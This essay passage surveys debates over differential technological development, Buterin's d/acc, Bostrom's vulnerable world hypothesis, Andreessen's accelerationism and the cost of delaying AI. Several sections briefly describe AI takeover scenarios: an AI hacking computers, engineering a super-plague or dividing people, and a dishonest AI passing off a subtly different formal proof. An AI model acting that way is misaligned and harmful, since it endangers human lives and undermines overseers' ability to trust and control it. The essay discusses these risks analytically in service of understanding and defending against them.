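A decision by biologists offers some support to both Crawford and Nielsen. Some had been working towards mirror bacteria, organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of the normal ones. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and they could spread unchecked. In 2024 many of these scientists published a joint warning in *Science* and abandoned the work without needing a disaster to persuade them, which is encouraging for Crawford. But their decision matters because few other people have the skills to make mirror bacteria, and Nielsen expects superintelligence to make such skills much more common.

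## Choosing which technologies to speed up

The biologists who gave up on mirror bacteria could hold the technology back because few other people knew how to make them. In *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), Nick Bostrom doubted that such restraint would work against anything cheap to build and profitable to sell. He argued that someone always gets around such bans, and that a single violation could be fatal if it led to the release of a machine that copies itself. But he thought people could still influence the order in which inventions arrive. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. In biology, for example, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long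 as possible.

Jason Crawford would rather choose which technologies to speed up than slow progress across the board. He thinks most risky technologies are also extremely valuable, so he wants people to have them safely rather than go without. Bostrom, by contrast, turned to this approach because he thought governments couldn't enforce bans.

### Changing the order of invention

Anders Sandberg, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, gives a historical example in his chapter *Differential Technology Development*. People could have discovered vaccines before they learned to cross oceans, and he argues that this would have prevented the huge epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas.

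Sandberg also helped to write a paper with nearly the same title, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), which adapts Bostrom's idea for governments and research funders. Sandbrink and colleagues sort technologies into four categories, which are easiest to see in the case of climate change:

- Risk-increasing technologies cause harm or could cause a catastrophe. Coal-fired power stations are an example.
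- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology, as when engineers fit a power station with equipment that captures its carbon dioxide.
- Defensive technologies reduce the harm but leave the dangerous technology as it is. A sea wall protects a town from rising water however much coal people burn.
- Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less risk, as solar panels do.

Solar power is also the best evidence that people can speed up a technology on purpose. Sandberg notes that the price of panels has fallen by about 20 percent each time total shipments have doubled. At that rate, ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase, cut the price by almost 90 percent. The people who bought expensive early panels therefore made cheap panels available sooner.

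Safety technologies often fail when engineers add them late. In the 1960s the American government began fitting nuclear weapons with locks that open only with a code. The armed forces resented the locks and, according to an account Sandberg cites, may have set the codes to all zeros.

Protective work has the advantage of needing less agreement than restraint does. Suppose ten laboratories could release a dangerous organism, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 65 percent. Bostrom, Sandberg and a colleague call this the unilateralist's curse. Good projects benefit from the same arithmetic. If each of ten funders has a 10 percent chance of seeing the value of a new vaccine, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will pay for it.

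### The urn of inventions

Slowing down a dangerous technology may require nearly everyone to cooperate. *The vulnerable world hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers what governments would have to do if some inventions were so dangerous that even one defector could cause a disaster.

Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes almost certain unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can't reliably prevent crime, no authority can make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few will always want to cause destruction. He defines devastation as the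 death of at least 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts more than ten years.

One of Bostrom's examples is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but before physicists understood them, nobody could have known that. If anyone could make a nuclear explosion from ordinary materials, punishing the culprits afterwards would be useless. Police would have to stop every attempt in advance, in every country. To show what this might take, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that constantly records sound and video. AI scans the recordings, and officers stop anyone who seems to be preparing an attack.

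He doesn't propose introducing the tags now. He writes that the case for surveillance and global government depends on how probable the hypothesis is, and that both measures have serious drawbacks. Critics often overlook these caveats, as one reader complained in the EA Forum discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*.

David Deutsch rejects both the argument and the remedy, which he called "a recipe for totalitarianism" in Walker's *Against Bayesianism*. He says the urn is misleading because every white ball reduces the number of black ones. For example, a society that understands viruses well has less to fear from a new one, even if nobody foresaw it. He also argues that earlier human species died out and earlier civilisations collapsed when a little more knowledge of hygiene or irrigation could have saved them, whereas no civilisation has perished from too much science.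 He adds that although a few people may want to destroy the world, many more can work on countermeasures.

His point about the urn is good, and Bostrom partly accepts it, since he describes vulnerabilities that close when a defence arrives. The historical argument is much weaker, because no earlier civilisation had the means to destroy everyone, and if one had done so, nobody would be here to discuss it. Having more people working on defence helps only if defending isn't far harder than attacking. Deutsch himself says people aren't doing enough about artificial pandemics, which is a reason to speed up defences specifically, not just science as a whole.

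*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Progress Forum, takes the urn more literally. It assumes that every black ball has at least one antidote, and argues that drawing many balls at once makes the antidote more likely to arrive in time. This is true, but the gain can be small. If an urn of 100 balls contains one black ball and one antidote, and people draw one ball at a time, the antidote has a 50 percent chance of coming out first. Drawing ten at a time raises the chance that it comes out before or with the black ball to only about 55 percent. If people could tell which of the two to develop first, and were right 80 percent of the time, their chance would be 80 percent. Speed matters more if a dangerous technology takes years to do its damage, because people then have time to find the antidote after the technology appears.

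The essay is more persuasive about the remedy. States carried out the killings that came closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of humanity, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodians. A world government able to watch everyone would have reason to crush its opponents, whatever its original purpose, and no rival could correct it. This is Premise 3 of the AI risk argument applied to a government. It is a strong reason not to build the panopticon, but the urn may still contain black balls, so people would need some other protection.

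### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, wants protection that doesn't give anyone too much power. He set out his programme, d/acc, in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to a manifesto with a similar title by Marc Andreessen. Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology is wonderful and that delaying it does great harm, but he considers AI fundamentally different from other technologies and wants people to be unusually careful with it.

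The essay divides defence into four kinds. Large-scale physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working in a war or disaster. Biological defence covers clean air, vaccines and early detection of disease. Cyberdefence protects computers and the data on them. Information defence helps people work out what is true. An example is Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a post on the social network X when users who usually disagree with each other rate the correction helpful.

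Buterin explained the emphasis on decentralisation to Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast by comparing landscapes. He thinks people on islands could value freedom and trade because attackers found them hard to reach, whereas people on the open Mongolian steppe had to kill or be killed. He wants technology to make the world more like mountains and rivers. The comparison oversimplifies history, since Britain used the safety of its island to conquer much of the world, but it explains why he prefers some defences to others. An air filter protects the people in a room without giving its maker any power over them, whereas a freedom tag does give its maker such power.

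He doesn't expect markets to pick the right technologies on their own. Nielsen, whose notes on the essay are mostly admiring, highlights its remark that "maximizing profit" won't necessarily direct investment well. For example, everyone who enters a building benefits if its air spreads less disease, but the owner pays for the improvement.

In January 2025, Buterin reported in *d/acc: one year later* that there had been progress on open-source vaccines, growing interest in indoor air, and a breakout year for prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Some governments had also begun using cryptographic proofs that let people show, for example, that they are over 18 without revealing who they are. At the first big d/acc conference, in November 2024, Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado, an economist in the progress movement, joined Buterin for the *d/acc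 closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024).

In the sequel, Buterin also admits that building defences may not be enough. He thought it quite likely that AI would match people in about three years and far exceed them three years after that, which would leave little time to make software secure or put filters in buildings. He therefore added two ways of restraining AI, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025).

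Legal liability is one approach. If AI developers, companies that deploy AI, and users had to pay for the harm AI causes, they would have a reason to be careful, and officials wouldn't have to decide in advance which systems were safe. Like insurance, liability wouldn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

The other is a "soft pause", which Buterin would support only if liability proved too weak. It would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. Manufacturers would build industrial AI chips that stop working unless they receive new digital signatures every week from several international bodies. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so the signatories couldn't shut down one country's chips and spare their own. If computing power doubles every year, a 90 percent cut would undo about three years of growth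 and a 99 percent cut nearly seven, though developers would keep any better methods they had found in that time.

A pause of this kind looks more practical than most bans. Sandberg compared past attempts to stop technologies and found that bans tend to work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, and when one authority makes the decision. They tend to fail when people can work cheaply and out of sight, as with encryption software in the 1990s. Advanced AI chips fit the first condition well, because a single company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. People in the industry have told Michael Nielsen that ASML's lead is enormous and surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks copying it might take well over ten years. But many people want AI, and the switch would work only on chips that already contain it, so governments would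 have to agree long before the emergency. The switch would also give a few institutions control over most of the world's AI, which is in tension with the rest of d/acc.

### Defences people are building

Collier and Crawford both praised Kevin Esvelt for proposing specific measures. His work includes germicidal ultraviolet light, monitoring of wastewater for new viruses, and security for the machines that make DNA.

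Far-UVC light, which could kill germs in occupied rooms, is attractive because nobody has to identify a germ first. It should work against both ordinary flu and a newly designed virus. DNA screening is more fragile, because companies that make DNA to order can check each request against a list of dangerous pathogens, but a new design may not resemble anything on the list. Sandberg therefore wants better methods than list-checking, and new safeguards for benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make DNA without placing an order.

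The Institute for Progress published *The Launch Sequence* (2025), a collection of proposals for science and security projects that companies are unlikely to fund unprompted. One of them, the Great Refactor, would use AI itself for defence, by translating important open-source software into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. Another would expand the sequencing of genetic material to detect new pathogens early. Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies, has run a programme called def/acc for founders of defensive start-ups.

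Buterin sees formal verification as one of the foundations of cyberdefence, according to Bitcoinist. Formal verification means writing a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property and having a computer check the proof. This used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem used AI to produce machine-checked security proofs for 123 software libraries, the shared components that programmers build into other software.

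Such proofs are narrow. A proof that a program can't make a certain kind of memory error doesn't rule out other flaws, and no proof can stop an employee from giving away a password. But within its limits a proof holds against any attacker, however intelligent, which is rare among defences.

### Knowing in advance what protects

Crawford asked Collier how anyone can know in advance which technologies will be beneficial and which harmful, or which programmes will promote each kind. Bostrom's 2002 paper is old enough to serve as a test of such foresight.

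Bostrom's paper gave a rough ranking, meant as a basis for discussion, of the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living, badly programmed superintelligence, and an engineered virus. Bostrom feared bacteria-sized robots that would feed on living matter and multiply until they had consumed the biosphere, and he thought they would be much easier to build than a defence against them. He counted superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting" because it could design the defence sooner, and people would eventually have to face its own dangers anyway.

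AI has since advanced much further than nanotechnology. Anyone who followed this advice in 2002 would have sped up the technology that AI safety researchers now fear most, to protect against robots that nobody has built. Collier found the passage "kind of wild to read now". In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) objected that a superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. He also wondered whether people's views on which technologies are protective simply reflect the danger they have heard most about recently.

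The same paper's advice on biology has aged much better. Vaccines, protective gear and diagnostic tests were what people needed when Covid-19 arrived. These technologies act directly on the danger, whereas a superintelligence could help with almost anything, including an attack. Sandberg similarly thinks people can judge a protective technology fairly well if its main effects are direct, but much less well if it has many uses. Judgement is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch what it does.

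Even a technology meant for defence can help an attacker. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles. Nielsen recalls that many analysts thought it would make war more likely, because a country safe from retaliation might strike first. Similarly, a government could vaccinate its own people before releasing a virus. Experts also miss some dangers entirely. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to design surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no use for his work and let him publish it, and American engineers used it to build the stealth bomber. Crawford notes that when X-rays were new, people worried about men looking through women's clothes, but not about burns or cancer.

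Nielsen concludes that people should keep re-examining whether a technology is protective, with help from independent and varied judges. Sandbrink and colleagues have become more modest too. They proposed a "principle" of responsible innovation in the original version of *Differential technology development* (2022), but their December 2023 revision offers "one lens" for finding options that people should then examine more broadly.

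People need more foresight to ban a technology than to fund one. A foundation that pays for air filters can stop if they don't work, and somebody else can fund a different idea, but a government that bans a whole field can do lasting damage if it has misjudged the field. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* gives the example of enriching uranium with lasers, which can produce fuel for reactors or for bombs. A ban would probably stop companies such as General Electric and Hitachi, which want to make reactor fuel, and have much less effect on North Korea. So Crawford's question is a better argument against slowing technologies down than against funding protective ones. It is also a problem for people who want to speed everything up, because if nobody can tell which technologies protect, nobody can be confident that the protective ones will develop faster than the dangerous ones.

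### When attackers have the same models

In comments quoted by Bitcoinist, Buterin expects that an AI trying to take over would hack computers, create a "super-plague" or turn people against one another. He wants defences against all three, but the AI that helps build these defences can also help someone get around them.

AI that finds software flaws may favour defenders, provided they use it first. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and a certain model can find 95 of them. If the program's maintainers run the model and fix what it finds before release, an attacker with the same model will find little or nothing. Attackers with a better model may still find some of the remaining five. Users who are slow to install the repaired version, such as a hospital running old software, are also at risk, because attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong.

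Biology is harder because nobody can quickly repair eight billion immune systems. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice who accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed every mouse without immunity and half of the vaccinated ones. An AI might design a vaccine as quickly as another AI designed the virus, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it while the virus spread by itself. Filters and far-UVC avoid this delay if people install them beforehand, because they work without anyone knowing what the attacker has made.

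Buterin told Wiblin that humanity can survive if attackers have the advantage in one domain, because strong defence in others can make up for it. He pointed out that cannons defeated castles, yet it isn't clear that warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. His argument is hard to accept when one of the domains is nuclear weapons, which no country can reliably stop. Secure computers might prevent an AI from taking over a laboratory, but they wouldn't help people already infected with a virus the AI had created.

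Buterin made a better argument in July 2025, in *My response to AI 2027*. In that forecast's bad ending, AI first cures most diseases and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin replied that a world with such advanced medicine would also have much better defences than today's, including clean air and constant testing for infections. He thought the forecast gave the attacker the full benefit of new technology and left everybody else roughly where they are now. That is a fair criticism, but his answer requires people to have built the defences by then, using AI that wasn't working for the attacker.

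Formal verification might let people use an AI they don't trust. It doesn't matter who wrote a proof, or why, because a small and well-understood program can check every step. People would still have to check that the proof established the property they needed, since a dishonest AI could prove something slightly different. Most other defences have no such check. Nobody can yet prove that a vaccine is safe without trying it on people, or that an AI system has the goals its makers intended.

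## Accelerationism and the cost of delay

Vitalik Buterin would accept a pause in AI as a last resort, but accelerationists think a pause would do great harm. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put this most bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), where he wrote that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

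### Precaution and permission

One of Andreessen's main targets is the precautionary principle. Under its mild form, people should act against a threat of serious or irreversible harm without waiting for scientific certainty. Governments endorsed a version of this form at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. Under its strict form, anyone who wants to introduce a technology must first show that it is safe.

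The policy analyst Adam Thierer argued in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* that people should be free to try new technologies unless somebody makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm. He thought that society could deal with most problems as they appeared, and that a government that planned around the worst outcomes would also prevent the best ones.

Strict precaution is hard to apply consistently. Delaying a medicine can kill people too, so the rule would forbid both releasing the drug and holding it back. Permissionless innovation works only if people survive their mistakes, and if Premise 4 is true, they would not survive their mistakes with AI. But Thierer's default of permissionless innovation has an exception for serious harm, so someone who accepts the default still has to decide whether the case against AI is compelling.

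### Andreessen's two essays

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World" on the website of his investment firm, a16z. The essay considers five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, worsen inequality or help bad people do bad things. He accepts only the last, and thinks criminal law and defensive uses of AI can deal with it. He also thinks nobody could stop AI, because it is made of "math and code" that anyone can learn from free courses. He worries most about Chinese dominance, so he wants America to drive AI into its economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can".

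Andreessen answers Premises 2 and 3 briefly. He writes that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals" because it isn't alive, and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* jokes that this sentence deserves a prize for the number of questionable assumptions it contains. A chess program isn't alive either, yet it reliably steers towards checkmate. Andreessen also predicts that AI will become "the control layer for everything in the world", which makes a toaster a poor comparison.

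Marc Andreessen's better challenge is to ask what would falsify the fear of AI, and how anyone could tell that danger was close. But he soon turns to motives. He divides supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in it, and "Bootleggers", who profit from it, as criminals profited from Prohibition. He counts paid safety researchers among the bootleggers. Their financial interest doesn't show that they are wrong, and the same suspicion applies at least as well to Andreessen, who invests in AI companies.

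The manifesto, published that October, reads more like a creed. Andreessen believes that everything good follows from growth, and that technology is the only limitless source of growth. He describes markets and technology together as a "techno-capital machine", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Nick Land, and defines accelerationism as deliberately driving technology forward so that the machine never stops. Near the end he lists his enemies, which include "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argues that this part spoiled a strong argument about the risks of slowing innovation.

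### Effective accelerationism

The manifesto's closing list of "patron saints" begins with Based Beff Jezos and bayeslord, pseudonymous founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc). 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen manifesto says AI regulation is a form of murder* pointed out that Andreessen had also added "e/acc" to his Twitter name. Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the chip company Extropic. In a conversation transcribed as *Twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he recalled that the group had bonded while "ripping on EAs and AI safety" and on people who want to control everyone else.

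In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff starts from the physicist Jeremy England's thermodynamic idea that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy from its surroundings and use it to preserve and copy itself. Life is one result, and e/acc treats civilisation and technology as later stages of the same process, which people should help along. Beff has no particular allegiance to biological life, because he thinks intelligence will have to move into other materials to spread to the stars. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a supporter agrees that people should align themselves with "the will of the universe", but wants humans to expand into the solar system this century.

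Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive, thought EA and e/acc were mostly the same people. Language Log's *Effective X* (2023) quotes him as saying that they differ only on "whether or not humanity getting wiped out is a problem". That is unfair to the many e/acc supporters who just want to build things without asking permission. Nadia Asparouhova is more sympathetic in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, and recalls how open-source programmers resisted restrictions on the use of their code.

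The physics can't justify the doctrine, because a tendency in nature isn't necessarily good. Tumours, for example, also capture energy and copy themselves. A supporter could give up the argument from physics and value intelligence wherever it exists, but it would then matter what the machines that replaced people were like, because they might feel nothing or use the galaxy's resources for something worthless. Trying to prevent those outcomes would be a form of alignment research.

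Someone who is indifferent to human survival also cannot easily complain that delay causes human deaths. Andreessen avoids this inconsistency because he insists that "the machines work for us" and that people will remain the masters of technology.

### What a year of delay costs

About 60 million people die each year out of some 8.2 billion, or 0.7 percent. Suppose that AI would end all death as soon as it arrived, and that only people now alive count. A one-year delay would then allow 60 million deaths. Each percentage point of extinction risk equals 82 million expected deaths, so the delay would prevent as many deaths as it allows if it cut the risk by about 0.7 percentage points.

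That calculation assumes the risk is fairly low. If AI had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, only half the people who died during the delay would otherwise have been saved, and reducing the risk by about 0.4 percentage points would be enough.

The necessary cut is harder to achieve when the starting risk is low. A year's work has to remove nearly three-quarters of a 1 percent risk, but only a fifteenth of a 10 percent risk. Two people who value lives in the same way can therefore disagree about a pause because they disagree about p(doom).

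The table shows how the break-even point changes with what AI can do and which people count. It assumes a low starting risk and, where future people count, 130 million births a year.

| What AI does | Who counts | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ends all death | People now alive | 0.7 points |
| Prevents half of all deaths | People now alive | 0.4 points |
| Adds 20 years to an average remaining life of 40 | People now alive | 0.2 points |
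| Ends all death | People now alive and those born in the next 100 years | 0.3 points |
| Ends all death | People now alive and those born in the next 1,000 years | 0.04 points |

The third row is measured in years of life. People who die during the delay lose 20 extra years each, whereas the average person would lose 60 years to extinction. Counting future people lowers the threshold for justifying a delay, because extinction would prevent their lives while a short delay would barely affect them. Jones found that counting them can favour AI, but he compared a world that has AI with one that never gets it. On Bostrom's arithmetic from 2003, with a billion years of future people, reducing extinction risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point would justify a one-year delay.

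Andreessen is right that delaying AI could lead to a great many deaths, but he leaves out the deaths that rushing it could cause. By his own reasoning, someone who rushed out a system and added one percentage point to the risk of human extinction would be responsible for 82 million expected deaths.

It also matters which kinds of AI would be delayed. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. A pause on the largest general-purpose models could leave specialised drug-design tools alone, though accelerationists can reply that the general models may turn out to be the best medical researchers. Slow clinical trials also help the case for delay less than one might think. If a cure needs ten years of trials after AI discovers it, discovering it a year later still means patients get it a year later.

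### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom had noticed long before 2026 that counting only present people favours speed. The point appears in *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on his 2014 book. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent. People who care only about their own survival should accept an even higher risk, so better safety techniques might encourage them to launch dangerous systems sooner.

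In the simplest model in Bostrom's 2026 paper, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If they survive its arrival, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for about 1,400 years on average. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction is below about 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of about 40 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the chance of extinction would have to be below about 33 percent.

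People can also wait for safer systems, so Bostrom works out how long they should. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death before superintelligence and m₁ the chance afterwards. Let p be the risk of extinction from launching today, and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. The best wait, in years, is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the amount in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once. Suppose that p is 20 percent and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, which makes r about 0.105. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, to match a remaining life of 40 years. Under the formula, the best wait is then about eight months.

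But 2.5 percent is more than three times the real death rate, which is about 0.7 percent. Many people are young, so most of those now alive will die decades from now. At the real rate, the optimal wait under the formula is almost twelve years, or somewhat less after accounting for aging during the wait. Bostrom's models therefore make a short delay look much more harmful than it is.

Bostrom's more detailed models favour a pause once developers have a system that could become superintelligent, because they can then study it directly instead of guessing from weaker ones. He expects very rapid safety gains for the first weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. He would have developers keep testing and use the results to decide when to launch. Andreessen's advice to go as fast as possible rules out such a pause.

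The best launch date also differs between people. Those who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so Bostrom thinks that prioritizing the worst-off strengthens the case for speed. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, is not persuaded, and in *Full speed ahead* he called accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances because he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

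When Bostrom discussed the paper online, readers objected that counting the years of life of people alive today leaves out what many of them want to happen after they die, such as for their children to be happy and for humanity to continue. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes and said that, all things considered, he would not endorse the paper's narrower view. But he argued that governments spend far more on their living citizens than on distant generations. Other readers pointed out that AI could lead to something worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls it, or that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom accepted that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer.

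### Fear, stagnation and tyranny

In 2025, in lectures in San Francisco and an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, Peter Thiel argued that constant talk of Armageddon could frighten people into accepting a world government that promises peace and safety. Thiel, who is a Christian, identifies the ruler of such a government with the Antichrist. He doesn't deny that nuclear weapons or AI are dangerous, but he thinks people who list existential risks tend to leave out a global tyranny that would stop science in the name of safety and make stagnation permanent.

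Bostrom takes a version of this danger seriously. He lists several ways a pause could go wrong, including an enforcement system that pushes the world towards totalitarianism and a temporary halt that hardens into a permanent ban. He compares the second to a swimmer who means to go in but finds the water cold and keeps deciding that a little later would be better. Even without this weakness of will, the people in charge might always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, unless one body controlled the timing.

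Nuclear power is the accelerationists' favourite precedent. Andreessen recalls that in 1973 President Nixon called for a thousand nuclear plants by 2000. America ended up with about a hundred and burned a great deal of coal, whose smoke has killed far more people than reactor accidents. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, which he believes was invented to stop nuclear power, and calls the result perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime.

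His history is too simple. The principle grew out of West German environmental law in the 1970s, when air pollution was a major concern. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and borrowing had become expensive. Regulation also contributed. France had regulators and anti-nuclear protesters too, but it built enough reactors to supply about 70 percent of its electricity.

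Nuclear history gives even less support to the fear of tyranny. Since 1970 most countries have promised by treaty not to build nuclear weapons and have admitted international inspectors, and no world government has followed. Andreessen says stopping AI would require "jackbooted thugs in black helicopters" to seize computer chips. That might be true of a ban on every small model, but a short pause on the most advanced systems would mainly involve large data centres, which are hard to hide. Thiel's argument is stronger against a permanent ban, because governments would have to watch more and more ordinary computers as better methods let people do more with them.

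Advanced AI could also help a tyrant who came to power in some other way. Douthat asked Thiel whether the Antichrist wouldn't use tools like those Thiel's own companies build, such as Palantir's data-analysis software. Thiel said he didn't think that was what he was doing. Andreessen thinks the Chinese government wants AI to control its population. Developing AI as fast as possible may therefore produce tools for tyranny before anyone has worked out how to restrain the people who use them.

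### Where the progress movement draws the line

Jason Crawford responded to e/acc in a late 2023 blog essay, *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future*, published soon after the struggle over who would run OpenAI. He wrote that he loved e/acc's boldness but found little in it beyond "memes and vibes". He wanted serious answers on risk and governance, partly because a fearful public would never accept a careless approach, and partly because one of the best features of a good future is "not dying". He wrote that "we can't yolo our way into it". After many readers focused on his opening criticisms of EA, he added that the essay was not a case against EA or concern about existential risk.

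Crawford doesn't address Beff's thermodynamics in his dismissal, though he was asking for a different kind of philosophy. Other progress writers were more welcoming to Andreessen. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Pethokoukis said he was "delighted" to interview him and that the manifesto confirmed his own new book had got the big things right.

Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote a more detailed reply to Andreessen. Ngo agrees that for almost all of history, technology and free markets have been the best way to improve the world, and he complains that a malaria vaccine spent 23 years in clinical trials. But he thinks technology has also made wars more destructive, allowed oppression on a larger scale and given reckless people more power to do harm. He would still call himself a techno-optimist if those were the only problems.

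AI changes Ngo's mind because he thinks the case for liberty depends on who is free. People who make their own decisions tend to improve the world by human standards, but AI agents that make many of the decisions will improve it by their own standards, which may be different. Ngo thinks AI will most likely have good values, but he wants to slow down before such a sharp change because humanity can't start again if it loses control. He also warns against invoking "humanity's entire future" to override long-tested principles, since people have justified atrocities that way.

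Ngo calls this position techno-humanism, a term he borrowed from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Crawford later chose the same word for the title of his book, and discussed who else had used it in *On “techno-humanism”* (Crawford, 2024). Both want an abundant future and think safety is part of getting there, but Ngo is more willing to go slowly.

*The Stories We Govern By*, a 2025 paper by Oldenburg and Papyshev, compares three rival pictures of AI risk but leaves out such positions. It covers Andreessen's manifesto, *The Problem* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and a statement by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which is concerned with harm to marginalised communities. It concludes that all three present the future as fixed unless people adopt a particular remedy: free markets, a global halt or community control, respectively. Oldenburg and Papyshev would prefer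 to see policies judged by their practical results.

That is a fair criticism of Andreessen, who treats almost any restraint as a step towards ruin. It is less fair to the other two, because a warning that something bad will happen unless people act can be correct. Oldenburg and Papyshev also chose only one text for each camp. They left out Crawford, Ngo and Bostrom, who share much of Andreessen's hope but would still slow down if they saw evidence that it was necessary.

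### Accelerationism in 2026

Support for acceleration no longer depends on e/acc. Oldenburg and Papyshev found accelerationist language in the American government's 2025 order on "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which presents AI as a race that the country must win. Andreessen's firm still promotes the manifesto, and on 1 January 2026 it reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a conversation between the firm's two founders.

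The label now covers people with little connection to e/acc's founders. Häggström applies it to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and to Bostrom, although Bostrom did more than almost anyone to make existential risk a subject of academic study. Bostrom bases his argument for speed on how many people now alive would survive, not on the will of the universe. His argument would favour a longer wait if he used those people's actual death rate.

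## Regulation and politics

Anyone who followed Andreessen's advice to go as fast as possible would know how to vote on almost any AI bill. People in the progress movement who take the danger more seriously needed a more detailed position, and Jason Crawford had one by June 2024, when he and Collier published their exchange.

He supported thorough testing of models before release, monitoring of models in use, and responsible scaling policies, in which a company plans stronger precautions for more capable models. He also wanted better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, whether or not AI caused them. He opposed new agencies to regulate AI, especially any that would have to approve systems before release and saw their job as ensuring that systems were "proven safe". He also opposed licences for AI chips, clusters of chips or training runs, along with any global tracking system to enforce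 them.

Companies can voluntarily do most of what Crawford supports, while everything he opposes would give governments new powers. He didn't say what should happen to a company that skips the tests or ignores the results, and legislators have argued about that for much of the time since.

### How safety rules became barriers

Crawford's distrust of agencies comes from other industries, such as nuclear power and medicine. He also wants Congress to reform the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), and nearly everyone in the movement wants cities to relax the zoning rules that stop people building homes. Legislators meant many of these rules to protect the public, but the movement complains that they became rigid. An official who approves a harmful drug may be held responsible, whereas patients who die waiting for a good one rarely learn that it existed, so agencies have more reason to add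 requirements than to drop them.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) only requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects and publish the results. But opponents can sue if a study misses something, so agencies write longer ones. Chilson and Smith (2025), in *Comment on Request for Information*, reported that the full studies completed in 2024 took an average of 3.8 years. They also reported that the Texas grid added 25 gigawatts between 2021 and 2023, while a much larger grid serving part of the eastern United States added 15. Texas connects new power stations quickly and cuts their output when the grid is full, whereas the eastern grid requires long studies first.

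Collier answered that a competent agency can be good for an industry, and gave aviation as her example. American regulators certify each new type of airliner before it carries passengers, and people fly partly because they trust that certification. Crawford opposes this kind of approval before release for AI.

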